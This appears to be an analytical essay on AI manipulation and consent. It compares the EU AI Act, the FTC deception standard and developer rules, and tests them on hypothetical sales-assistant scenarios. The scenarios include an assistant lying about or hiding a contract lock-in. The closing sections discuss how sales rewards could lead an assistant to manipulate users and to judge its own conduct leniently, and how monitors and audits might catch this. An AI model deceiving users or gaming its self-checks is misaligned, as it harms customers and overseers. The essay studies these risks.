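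The companion apps that pleaded with departing users are a less certain case. An extra minute or two of chat is trivial once, but may not be if it happens every evening for a year. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission considered that Article 5 already covers the most harmful forms of addictive design and of *dark patterns*, interfaces that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. It added that companion and mental-health chatbots may fall under the ban if they manipulate people harmfully, and that it would keep watching them.

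Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. A violation also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people may already be less able to make one. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation here because anyone may feel it, but a system that exploits a lonely user can still violate Article 5(1)(a).

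### Agreeing to the method

The European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion to mark the limits of the ban. A system that persuades lawfully is open about its aims, gives people relevant, accurate information, and leaves them able to weigh it. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion benefits both sides.

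The Commission says consent "plays an important role in certain cases". For example, a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster is not manipulative if it works transparently and users freely choose it, knowing what it does. Another example is psychological treatment that uses subliminal techniques with the patient's explicit consent and follows medical law and standards.

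In both examples, the person agrees to the technique before it affects her. By contrast, if a shop's chatbot uses hidden cues to sell a subscription, a customer who says yes has agreed to the subscription but not to the cues, so her agreement does not excuse their use. The Commission holds that when people are unaware of a manipulative technique or its impact, this "negates the freedom of choice". That is much closer to the canonical view than to commonsense consent, since most of Sommers's respondents thought that Ann acted voluntarily despite Kevin's lie.

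Contrasting manipulation with persuasion is less useful when the signs of manipulation conflict. The model that Akbulut and colleagues told to hide its goal but not to deceive anyone does not meet the requirement of openness, even if everything it said was true and relevant. Advertisers also want to sell things whether or not the customer benefits, but the Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The definitions are circular at the crucial point: manipulation undermines autonomy, persuasion respects it, and a material distortion of behavior is one that goes beyond lawful persuasion.

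### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The amended text, available online as *Prohibited AI Practices*, requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Article 5(1)(a) still has no exception for consent.

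The difference makes sense because the two rules protect people in different positions. The person in the image has a right over how others depict her, and she can waive it. The user of a manipulative chatbot agrees only after the manipulation that the law is meant to prevent. But the new ban still leaves a question about lies. Suppose a man agrees to an intimate image because a company falsely promises to pay him. The article requires his consent to be informed, but does not specify which false beliefs would make it uninformed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not settle this because, as the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, they do not cover the new bans.

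The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026. When the European Commission consulted member states about the list of banned practices, most saw no need to change it and noted that practical experience was limited. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices.

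Other duties apply without proof that a system harmed anyone. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots must now identify themselves as automated, and developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. The Commission expects disclosure to reduce deception but accepts in its guidelines that people may sometimes still be misled. This is consistent with the shopping experiments, in which "Sponsored" labels had a weak effect.

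### The American standard for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, set out its standard for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was misled. If a seller targets a particular group, such as the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

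Ordinary people's views therefore matter as evidence of what a claim conveys. In the case of William and the "No Fee Financing" flyer, most laypeople thought he had consented to the fee, but that finding has no bearing on whether the flyer was deceptive. To test that, researchers could show people the flyer and ask whether they expected to pay a fee. If they did not, the contract's fine print would not necessarily protect the dealer from liability, because reasonable customers may never read it.

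The FTC's deception standard mostly uses materiality in place of the AI Act's significant-harm test. A false claim that is likely to change what people buy is harmful enough, even if each customer loses only a few dollars. The standard also covers half-truths, so the FTC could object to a shopping chatbot that gives one-sided descriptions if users reasonably take them for neutral advice.

A chatbot might beg a user not to leave without misleading her about anything. The FTC would then have to rely on its power over unfair practices, which is separate from its power over deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company could reply that its users were free to close the app. That freedom matters here as a reason to think they could have avoided the injury, not as proof that they validly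 consented. Both powers concern commerce, so they are a poor fit for a chatbot that argues about politics and sells nothing.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules cover more of ordinary conversation than laws do, but the companies can revise them. Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models in what it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version prohibits lies, including white lies, and false impressions created by true statements or selective framing. Claude must not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

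These requirements apply whether or not the user ends up agreeing. A prior request can matter, because the honesty rules apply only to sincere statements. A user who asks for a one-sided essay or a role-play knows what she is getting, much like the language learner who chose subliminal lessons.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. The honesty rules also covered withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Businesses that build on the models could have them present a particular perspective, but could not have them lie or conceal things in ways that interfere with a user's ability to give fully informed consent, for example to a financial decision. The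 model is meant to protect the user's consent, and a yes based on concealed facts would not satisfy the rule.

Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a danger to monitor in its most capable models. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets a capability threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The company uses the threshold to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't cover how a model should answer a user who is about to close a chat or buy a book.

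| Rule | Role of the user's consent | Materiality | Disclosure | Harm | Manipulation without falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Can excuse a technique she knowingly accepted, according to the guidelines | A decision she would not otherwise have made | Helps, but may not be enough | Significant harm, actual or likely | Covered |
| FTC deception standard | Not a defense | Likely to affect her choice | Must correct the misleading impression | No separate proof needed | Half-truths covered; other cases only if unfair |
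| Anthropic's constitution | A request for persuasion or role-play changes what counts as dishonest | Not required | Reluctance to disclose is a warning sign | Not required | Covered |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Informed consent needs protection | Matters for omissions | Hiding relevant facts counts as steering | Not required | Covered |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not part of the threshold | Substantial change in beliefs and behavior | Not part of the threshold | Severe scale | Covered |

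### Points the rules leave open

These rules address truthful manipulation but do not define it clearly. The Commission says an appreciable impairment must be substantial, but not how large that is. Anthropic's ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses clearly covers invented deadlines, but it is less clear whether it covers mentioning a real deadline when a tired user is most likely to give in. OpenAI prohibits selective emphasis, but any answer of reasonable length has to leave something out.

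Whose purposes count is also uncertain. OpenAI's rule about steering concerns the model's own agenda, whereas the chatbots in the shopping experiments were following a seller's. The rule about informed consent covers some of these cases, but a business may legitimately have its assistant recommend its own products. It is hard to decide how much of that commercial purpose the assistant has to reveal, and the rules do not set a fixed amount.

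The examples of consent given in advance are unusually clear. The language learner knows that the program uses subliminal techniques and why. Suppose instead that a user tells a fitness chatbot to do "whatever it takes" to make her exercise, and it later shames her about her weight. She agreed to some kind of pressure, but probably not to that. Whether her request covers the shaming depends on how specific her consent was.

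## Comparing standards an AI system could apply to its own persuasion

Suppose a phone company uses an AI assistant to sell its plans. Ines, a customer who pays month by month, tells the assistant that she will change plans only if the new one has no lock-in, a minimum period during which she would have to pay to leave. The assistant could get her agreement in several ways:

- (a) The new plan has a two-year lock-in, and the assistant tells her that it has none.
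- (b) The assistant says it is moving her to a new phone plan, but signs her up for home broadband instead. The broadband has no lock-in.
- (c) The new plan has a two-year lock-in. The assistant replies, truthfully, that the plan is cheaper and has no joining fee, and never mentions the lock-in.
- (d) The new plan really has no lock-in, but Ines can't decide whether she wants it. The assistant truthfully says that the price goes up at midnight, and tells her that she is obviously a shrewd customer. She says yes without thinking about it.

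The assistant could judge its own conduct by at least five tests:

1. *Lay consent test*: influence is acceptable if ordinary people would say that the user consented.
2. *Lay wrongness test*: influence is unacceptable if ordinary people would condemn it.
3. *But-for test*: influence is unacceptable if the user would have refused but for a false belief the persuader caused.
4. *Disclosure test*: influence is unacceptable if it would stop working once somebody explained it to the user.
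5. *Reasoning test*: influence is unacceptable if it gets around the user's judgment.

The table gives the likely verdicts. "Data" means researchers have asked people about a similar case involving a human persuader, and "extrapolated" means the verdict goes beyond the cases they tested. The unmarked verdicts follow from the story and the wording of the test. In a real conversation, someone would have to find out what Ines believed and what she would have done.

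| Test | (a) False denial | (b) Different product | (c) Omission | (d) Hurry and flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay consent | Acceptable (data) | Narrowly unacceptable (data) | Acceptable (extrapolated) | Acceptable (extrapolated) |
| Lay wrongness | Unacceptable (data) | Unacceptable (extrapolated) | Probably unacceptable (extrapolated) | Uncertain (extrapolated) |
| But-for | Unacceptable | Unacceptable if she would have refused broadband | Unacceptable if the assistant caused her false belief | Acceptable |
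| Disclosure | Unacceptable | Unacceptable if she would have refused broadband | Unacceptable | Probably acceptable (extrapolated) |
| Reasoning | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Probably unacceptable |

### What ordinary people would say

The consent verdicts in (a) and (b) come from the shopping story. Sommers's respondents leaned towards consent when a salesperson lied about whether a purchase counted towards a trip, and slightly against it when the salesperson passed off a camera as a bicycle.

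The evidence on omissions is thinner. In one of the fine-print experiments, removing the seller's false promise made little difference to whether people thought the contract would be enforced. But that contract stated the fee, so the result is relevant only if Ines's contract states the lock-in. The question was also about enforcement, not consent. For (d), the capacity findings suggest that people would accept a yes given without thinking as consent, though in those stories nobody had set out to keep the person from thinking.

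The wrongness verdict in (a) is safer, because people strongly condemned Frank for lying to Ellen, and only a third thought it fair to hold William to the fee. Whether they would condemn the assistant in (d) is harder to predict. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) cites studies by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis which found that how serious people think manipulation is depends on the context. He also notes that people often don't find manipulative marketing deeply troubling. They might therefore tolerate flattery from an assistant that sells phone plans but condemn it from one that gives medical advice.

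One argument for lay standards is that buyers and sellers already share expectations about persuasion. Ines expects a salesperson to praise the product but not to invent its terms. If the assistant keeps to those expectations, she can protect herself without reading the developer's policy. The company also benefits because it can ask a sample of people about a doubtful tactic before using it. Sommers makes a related point about criminal law, citing a 1931 case for the principle that people deserve notice of what is unlawful "in language that the common world will understand".

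Another argument is that experts may not deserve the last word. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the specialists who write an AI company's rules often work for that company. A definition that allowed the assistant to rush customers would benefit the seller. Asking ordinary people would be a check on such definitions.

Lay standards, however, are less predictable than they seem. When Bill Cosby stood trial for sexual assault, the first jury deadlocked over whether the complainant had consented. The second jury asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. According to Sommers, he gave no further guidance and said that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". Jurors have time to deliberate, but an assistant would have to predict their answer in seconds. Its prediction could also be wrong, since language models rated the customer's consent much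 lower than people did.

A stronger objection to the lay consent test is that it would allow the assistant to lie to Ines about the lock-in. People can think she consented without thinking the lie was acceptable. Many respondents thought Ellen had consented but still condemned Frank. If Ines consented, she can't complain that the company changed her plan without her agreement, but she can still complain that its assistant lied to her. Sommers herself warns that public surveys don't necessarily show what is morally right or what the law should be.

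A defender could reword the test to ask whether people would say that Ines consented to the *method*, as the language learner consented to subliminal lessons. Presumably hardly anyone would say she consented to the lie. But Sommers's findings are about agreement to sex, surgery and purchases, so they would not support this different test.

The lay wrongness test avoids this problem, but people may condemn an honest argument because they dislike its conclusion. An assistant that used accurate evidence to persuade someone to leave her religion might fail the test in a devout town and pass it in a secular one, even if it said the same things in both.

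Klenk raises a problem for both lay tests. He imagines a generative AI system that leads its users to regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion, and argues that designers should not simply revise their theory of manipulation to match the users' new views. An assistant that talks to a large part of the population could gradually weaken the standard that is supposed to restrain it, and people surveyed later would then see nothing wrong with its covert influence.

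### False beliefs that decide the matter

The but-for test gives the right result for the lie about the lock-in, because Ines had said what would make her refuse and the assistant concealed it. The usual objection is that a deal-breaker can be trivial or impossible to know about. Suppose the assistant tells Ines, in good faith but wrongly, that the company's call center is in Leeds. It is in Cardiff, and Ines would have refused had she known, because she once had a miserable experience with a call center there. The assistant fails the test because of an error that nobody could have expected to matter.

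One reply is to count only deal-breakers that the assistant knows about or could reasonably foresee. Bromwich and Millum limit their account to cases in which the liar had reason to think the fact would decide whether the other person consented. This limit also suits software because it doesn't require the assistant to have intentions like a person's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, such as by its designers' intentions or by the effects that were foreseeable. It compares the use of foreseeable effects to negligence, in which a person can be at fault for harm she should have anticipated.

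With this limit, the mistake about Cardiff meets the standard. If Ines had said she would never deal with a company in Cardiff, a false answer would fail, even if her reason were silly. She decides what is trivial, and the assistant is responsible only for what it could know. The lock-in would count even if she had never mentioned it, because many customers care about being able to leave.

The limit gives a company a reason to keep its assistant ignorant, because an assistant that never asks what customers want will know of fewer deal-breakers. To prevent this, "foreseeable" has to include what a careful seller would find out, and the assistant should state the ordinary terms of a plan, such as its price and length, without being asked.

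Whether the test covers the omission in (c) depends on what counts as causing a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells her about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but she concludes that flying is more dangerous than it is. Similarly, if Ines says that she won't accept a lock-in and the assistant responds by listing the plan's attractions, she will infer that the plan has no lock-in, and the assistant will have caused that false belief. But if she never mentions lock-ins and already assumes that all phone plans are monthly, the assistant only benefits from a false belief she already had. To cover this case, the test would have to include false beliefs that the persuader knowingly leaves in place.

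Even the extended test is too lenient in one respect. Suppose the assistant tells the same lie to Ines's neighbor, who intends to keep the plan for years and doesn't care about lock-ins. He would have agreed without the lie, so the lie passes the test. A developer therefore needs a separate rule against lying that applies whether or not the lie changes the person's decision.

The test also requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues describe how hard this is for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. We can't tell whether such a system has changed a user's preferences for the worse just by comparing them with her earlier ones, because people change anyway, often for the better. We could compare her with someone who doesn't use the system, but that person might be seeing random posts, a competitor's recommendations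 or nothing at all, and each comparison could give a different answer.

The but-for test needs a narrower comparison, in which Ines has the same conversation with the same assistant but knows about the lock-in. That question is at least clear, and Ines answered it in advance by stating her condition, which most users do not do.

Finally, the test doesn't cover the hurry and flattery in (d), because Ines knows the terms and the deadline is real. We would have to stretch the test a long way to cover the case even if she falsely believed she was unusually shrewd and would have refused without that belief. If she really were shrewd, the test wouldn't apply at all.

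### Explaining the influence to the user

The disclosure test corresponds to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, which Klenk calls perhaps the most influential idea about manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that covertly influencing someone means influencing her in a way she isn't conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. According to Carroll and colleagues, this matters because someone who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. On their view, a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is persuaded.

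The test works well in (a) and (c). If someone told Ines, "The assistant kept quiet about the lock-in because you would have refused", she would refuse. The test also catches the omission without requiring an argument about who caused her belief.

Before applying it, we have to decide what the explanation should include. Klenk asks whether hidden influence means hiding the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the fact that an AI system produced the message. In (d), the assistant could tell Ines that the company wants her to switch, which she presumably knows, or that it mentioned the midnight deadline because customers who feel hurried stop comparing prices. The second explanation is much more likely to make her pause.

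Some manipulation works even on people who know about it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom Klenk cites, imagines an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers. The buyers may know what he is doing and still feel at home. Klenk adds the "roach motel", an interface that makes cancelling a service tiresome. Its victims often know what is happening. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails in cases such as guilt trips.

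Similarly, shoppers in the e-book experiment chose sponsored books nearly as often when the chatbot labeled them as sponsored, and few reversed their choice after the researchers explained the study. So (d) probably passes, because Ines may hurry even if she understands that the deadline is there to hurry her.

Some defenders of the hidden-influence view would say that open pressure is coercion, not manipulation. Carroll and colleagues use "coercion" for influence that a person is aware of but does not assent to. But they also cite a definition on which coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option. The buyers who smell the cookies can still walk out, so they are not coerced under that definition. Renaming the tactic also would not settle whether the assistant may use it.

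The test can also rule out innocent influence. A tutor might calm a nervous student by telling him that most people find this chapter hard. If she added that she had said it to calm him, it might not work as well. An assistant that avoided every influence that explaining might weaken would be rather cold. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that influences which soothe people's insecurities are manipulative but often harmless, and that they make social life easier.

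Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation must be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, which shifts part of the burden from the manipulator to them. A phone company could likewise add a notice about sales techniques to its chat window and claim to have passed the test. To prevent this, the test should depend on whether customers choose differently once they understand the technique.

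Passing the disclosure test is therefore weak evidence that an influence is acceptable, but failing it is more informative. If the assistant can make the sale only while Ines doesn't know how it is persuading her, somebody should find out why, even if the reason is occasionally as harmless as the tutor's.

### Getting around the user's judgment

The reasoning test seems to describe what is wrong with hurrying and flattering Ines, but how it applies depends on what counts as bypassing her judgment.

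The simplest interpretation is that the influence bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would exclude ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips and nagging, because the victim still thinks about what to do. Ines thinks about the deadline too, if only for a moment. Counting every influence that isn't purely rational would make it manipulative to show graphic pictures of the effects of smoking or to dress up for a job interview.

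Klenk points out that accepting someone's word also bypasses conscious deliberation. This is a particular problem for a test of AI assistants, because a user who asks which of two plans is cheaper and believes the answer has let the assistant do the comparison for her. If that counted as manipulation, almost every useful answer would be manipulative.

The lie in (a) poses the opposite problem for this interpretation. The assistant hasn't bypassed Ines's judgment, because she reasons correctly from the false statement that the plan has no lock-in. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, explains why this doesn't excuse the lie. He thinks manipulators use our capacity to respond to reasons and turn it against us. The lie works only because Ines checks each offer against her condition that there be no lock-in.

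Robert Noggle's more detailed account compares a person's state of mind with an ideal in which her beliefs are true, her emotions fit the situation, and she gives most attention to what is most relevant to her choice. In his 1996 version, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. The lie gives Ines a false belief. The omission does the same, and also draws her attention to the joining fee and away from the length of the contract. The hurry makes her pay more attention to the clock than to whether she wants the plan. On this account, the assistant would fail in all three cases, and in (b) as well, provided it was trying to produce these effects.

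Like other trickery accounts, this one has trouble with open pressure such as nagging. Klenk notes that, mainly for this reason, Noggle had revised it by 2020 to say that a manipulator intends to induce a mistake. In Noggle's 2025 version, trickery causes a mistaken state of mind, while pressure causes *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether this explanation will convince people. The appeal to akrasia doesn't quite fit Ines in (d), because she had not reached a judgment to act against. Noggle would have to say that she made some other mistake, such as giving the deadline too much weight.

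The condition about trying is also a problem, because software that keeps whichever message sells most may mislead people without anyone intending it. Klenk's own proposal is the *indifference criterion*, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. He allows us to replace aims with functions, so the criterion can apply to a system that has no intentions. Mentioning the deadline is manipulative if the assistant does it because hurried customers buy, but not if it does it because Ines would want to know that the price is about to rise, even though the words are the same.

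Klenk also suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. A developer could, for example, rerun the conversation with Ines, instructing the assistant only to help her decide. If the second version mentions the lock-in and the first doesn't, the omission probably served the sale. If the second mentions the deadline once and the first mentions it four times, each time with a compliment, that is also a warning sign.

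This seems the best version of the reasoning test, because it applies to lies, omissions and pressure without ruling out every appeal to emotion. But Klenk admits he needs to say more about what revealing reasons involves. He also sees a risk that generative AI systems would count as manipulative by their nature, since they produce text regardless of whether it is true. A criterion that counted them all as manipulative wouldn't help the phone company decide what its assistant may say.

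Reasoning also depends on other people more than the test suggests. In *Scaffolding informed consent* (2024), Wilkinson and Levy argue that we routinely leave part of our thinking to others. Passengers rely on the bus driver to know the route. One partner in a couple may keep track of birthdays and the other of bills. People may also need help working out what their own values imply. A patient who values independence may not know which of two treatments fits that value until she has talked to someone she trusts. Wilkinson and Levy conclude that we should protect patients' decisions only from undesired influence.

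If they are right, an assistant that refused to recommend anything, to avoid bypassing its user's judgment, could leave her less able to make the choice she wants. Suppose Ines has been meaning to switch for two years and tells the assistant, "Please push me, or I'll put it off again." Reminding her of the deadline would help her do what she has decided.

Carroll and colleagues mention that people could be asked which influences they want. For example, a social media company could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, and its software could take their answers into account. They note that the company's interests may conflict with those answers and that some wishes may be unethical to satisfy. But an answer Ines gives before the sales conversation is better evidence of what she wants than her approval afterwards, because the assistant has not yet had a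 chance to influence her.

### Combining the tests

No single test handles all of Ines's cases well, so one could combine several and forbid influence that fails any of them. Some researchers have defined manipulation this way. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, according to Klenk, proposed in 2021 that AI systems manipulate by bypassing rationality, by trickery or by pressure. They chose a broad definition because they thought covering more cases would be safer, but acknowledged that it might be too broad.

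Klenk objects that a combined definition has all the false positives of its parts. If the disclosure test wrongly flags the tutor, so does any combination that includes it. If four tests each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest conversations, and their errors are independent, the combination will wrongly flag about 19 percent.

He also objects that a combination doesn't explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common, and that different kinds call for different responses. A disclaimer, for example, may counteract hidden influence but do nothing about pressure. The objection is serious for a philosophical theory but less so for an assistant, which doesn't need a definition to know what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Barnhill's advice for applied ethics to identify the particular feature that makes people suspect manipulation, then ask whether that sort of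 influence is objectionable. Cass Sunstein similarly thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

For the phone company, a combined standard could be a series of checks before each sale, each with its own remedy. The assistant would first compare the product on the order with the one Ines agreed to, and cancel the order if they differ. It would then check whether it had said anything false, or had left her with a false belief about something it knew, or should have expected, would matter to her, and correct her if so. Finally, it would use Klenk's comparison to look for pressure that wouldn't have helped her decide, and offer her more time if it found any. The false alarms matter less if the remedies are this easy, since mentioning a lock-in to someone who doesn't care takes one sentence. They would matter much more if the assistant refused to help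 after every alarm.

The series includes a check on the product because the but-for test can miss a case like (b). Ines might have been happy with the broadband if the assistant had offered it openly, in which case its lie concealed no deal-breaker. But she never agreed to buy broadband, and people leaned slightly towards denying consent in the similar camera and bicycle case. If ordinary people would say that Ines did not consent, the assistant has a good reason to stop, but their saying that she did would not permit it to lie to her.

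The lay wrongness test could be useful outside the conversation. A company could periodically show a varied group of people what its assistant said, what it left out and what the seller had told it to do, and ask whether they object. If they did, the company would have reason to review the tactic, even if it had passed the other checks. Their approval would be weaker evidence that the tactic is acceptable, because Klenk worries that AI systems may change what people are willing to accept.

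### When the assistant applies the tests to itself

If the phone company pays for sales and rewards its assistant for them in training, the assistant would have an incentive to approve the conduct it is judging. Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify such incentives. A system has an incentive to control something if it can affect its reward through that thing. The assistant's words affect what Ines believes about the lock-in, her belief affects whether she switches, and a switch earns the reward. So the assistant has an incentive to influence that belief. It might not act on this incentive, because it may have had too little training or ability to learn to do so.

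The same training could make the assistant lenient in judging its own messages. Suppose it drafts each message, checks it against the tests, and sends it if it passes. Approving a doubtful message about the lock-in makes a sale more likely, so training would reinforce the lenient verdict along with the message, even if nobody at the company wanted this. This is a prediction from how rewards work, not an experimental result.

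Some of the checks are easier to apply leniently than others. Ordinary software can check whether the order says "broadband" and whether the contract has a lock-in. But there is no record of whether Ines would have agreed anyway, or whether she would still agree if she understood the tactic. An assistant with an incentive to answer yes to these questions could nearly always find a reason to. It is safer to put the burden of proof on the company here, so that a doubtful answer counts as a failure.

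A separate system could judge the assistant's persuasion, provided nobody rewards it for sales. It would need to see the contract terms and the seller's instructions to the assistant as well as the transcript because, as Klenk points out, the same words can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Even then, if both systems came from the same developer, they might have learned the same mistaken ideas about acceptable persuasion.

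Auditors could also test how the assistant responds to different incentives. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this definition could help measure intent, because a system that adjusts its behavior to keep its influence over someone seems to be planning. An auditor might train one copy of the assistant to increase sales and another to increase the number of customers who are still content after a year. If only the second copy mentioned the lock-in, it would be hard to believe that the first left it out for brevity.

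Such tests require access to the system and its records, which a company may not want to give. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that owners of recommender systems rarely allowed this kind of research, because the findings might damage their reputation.
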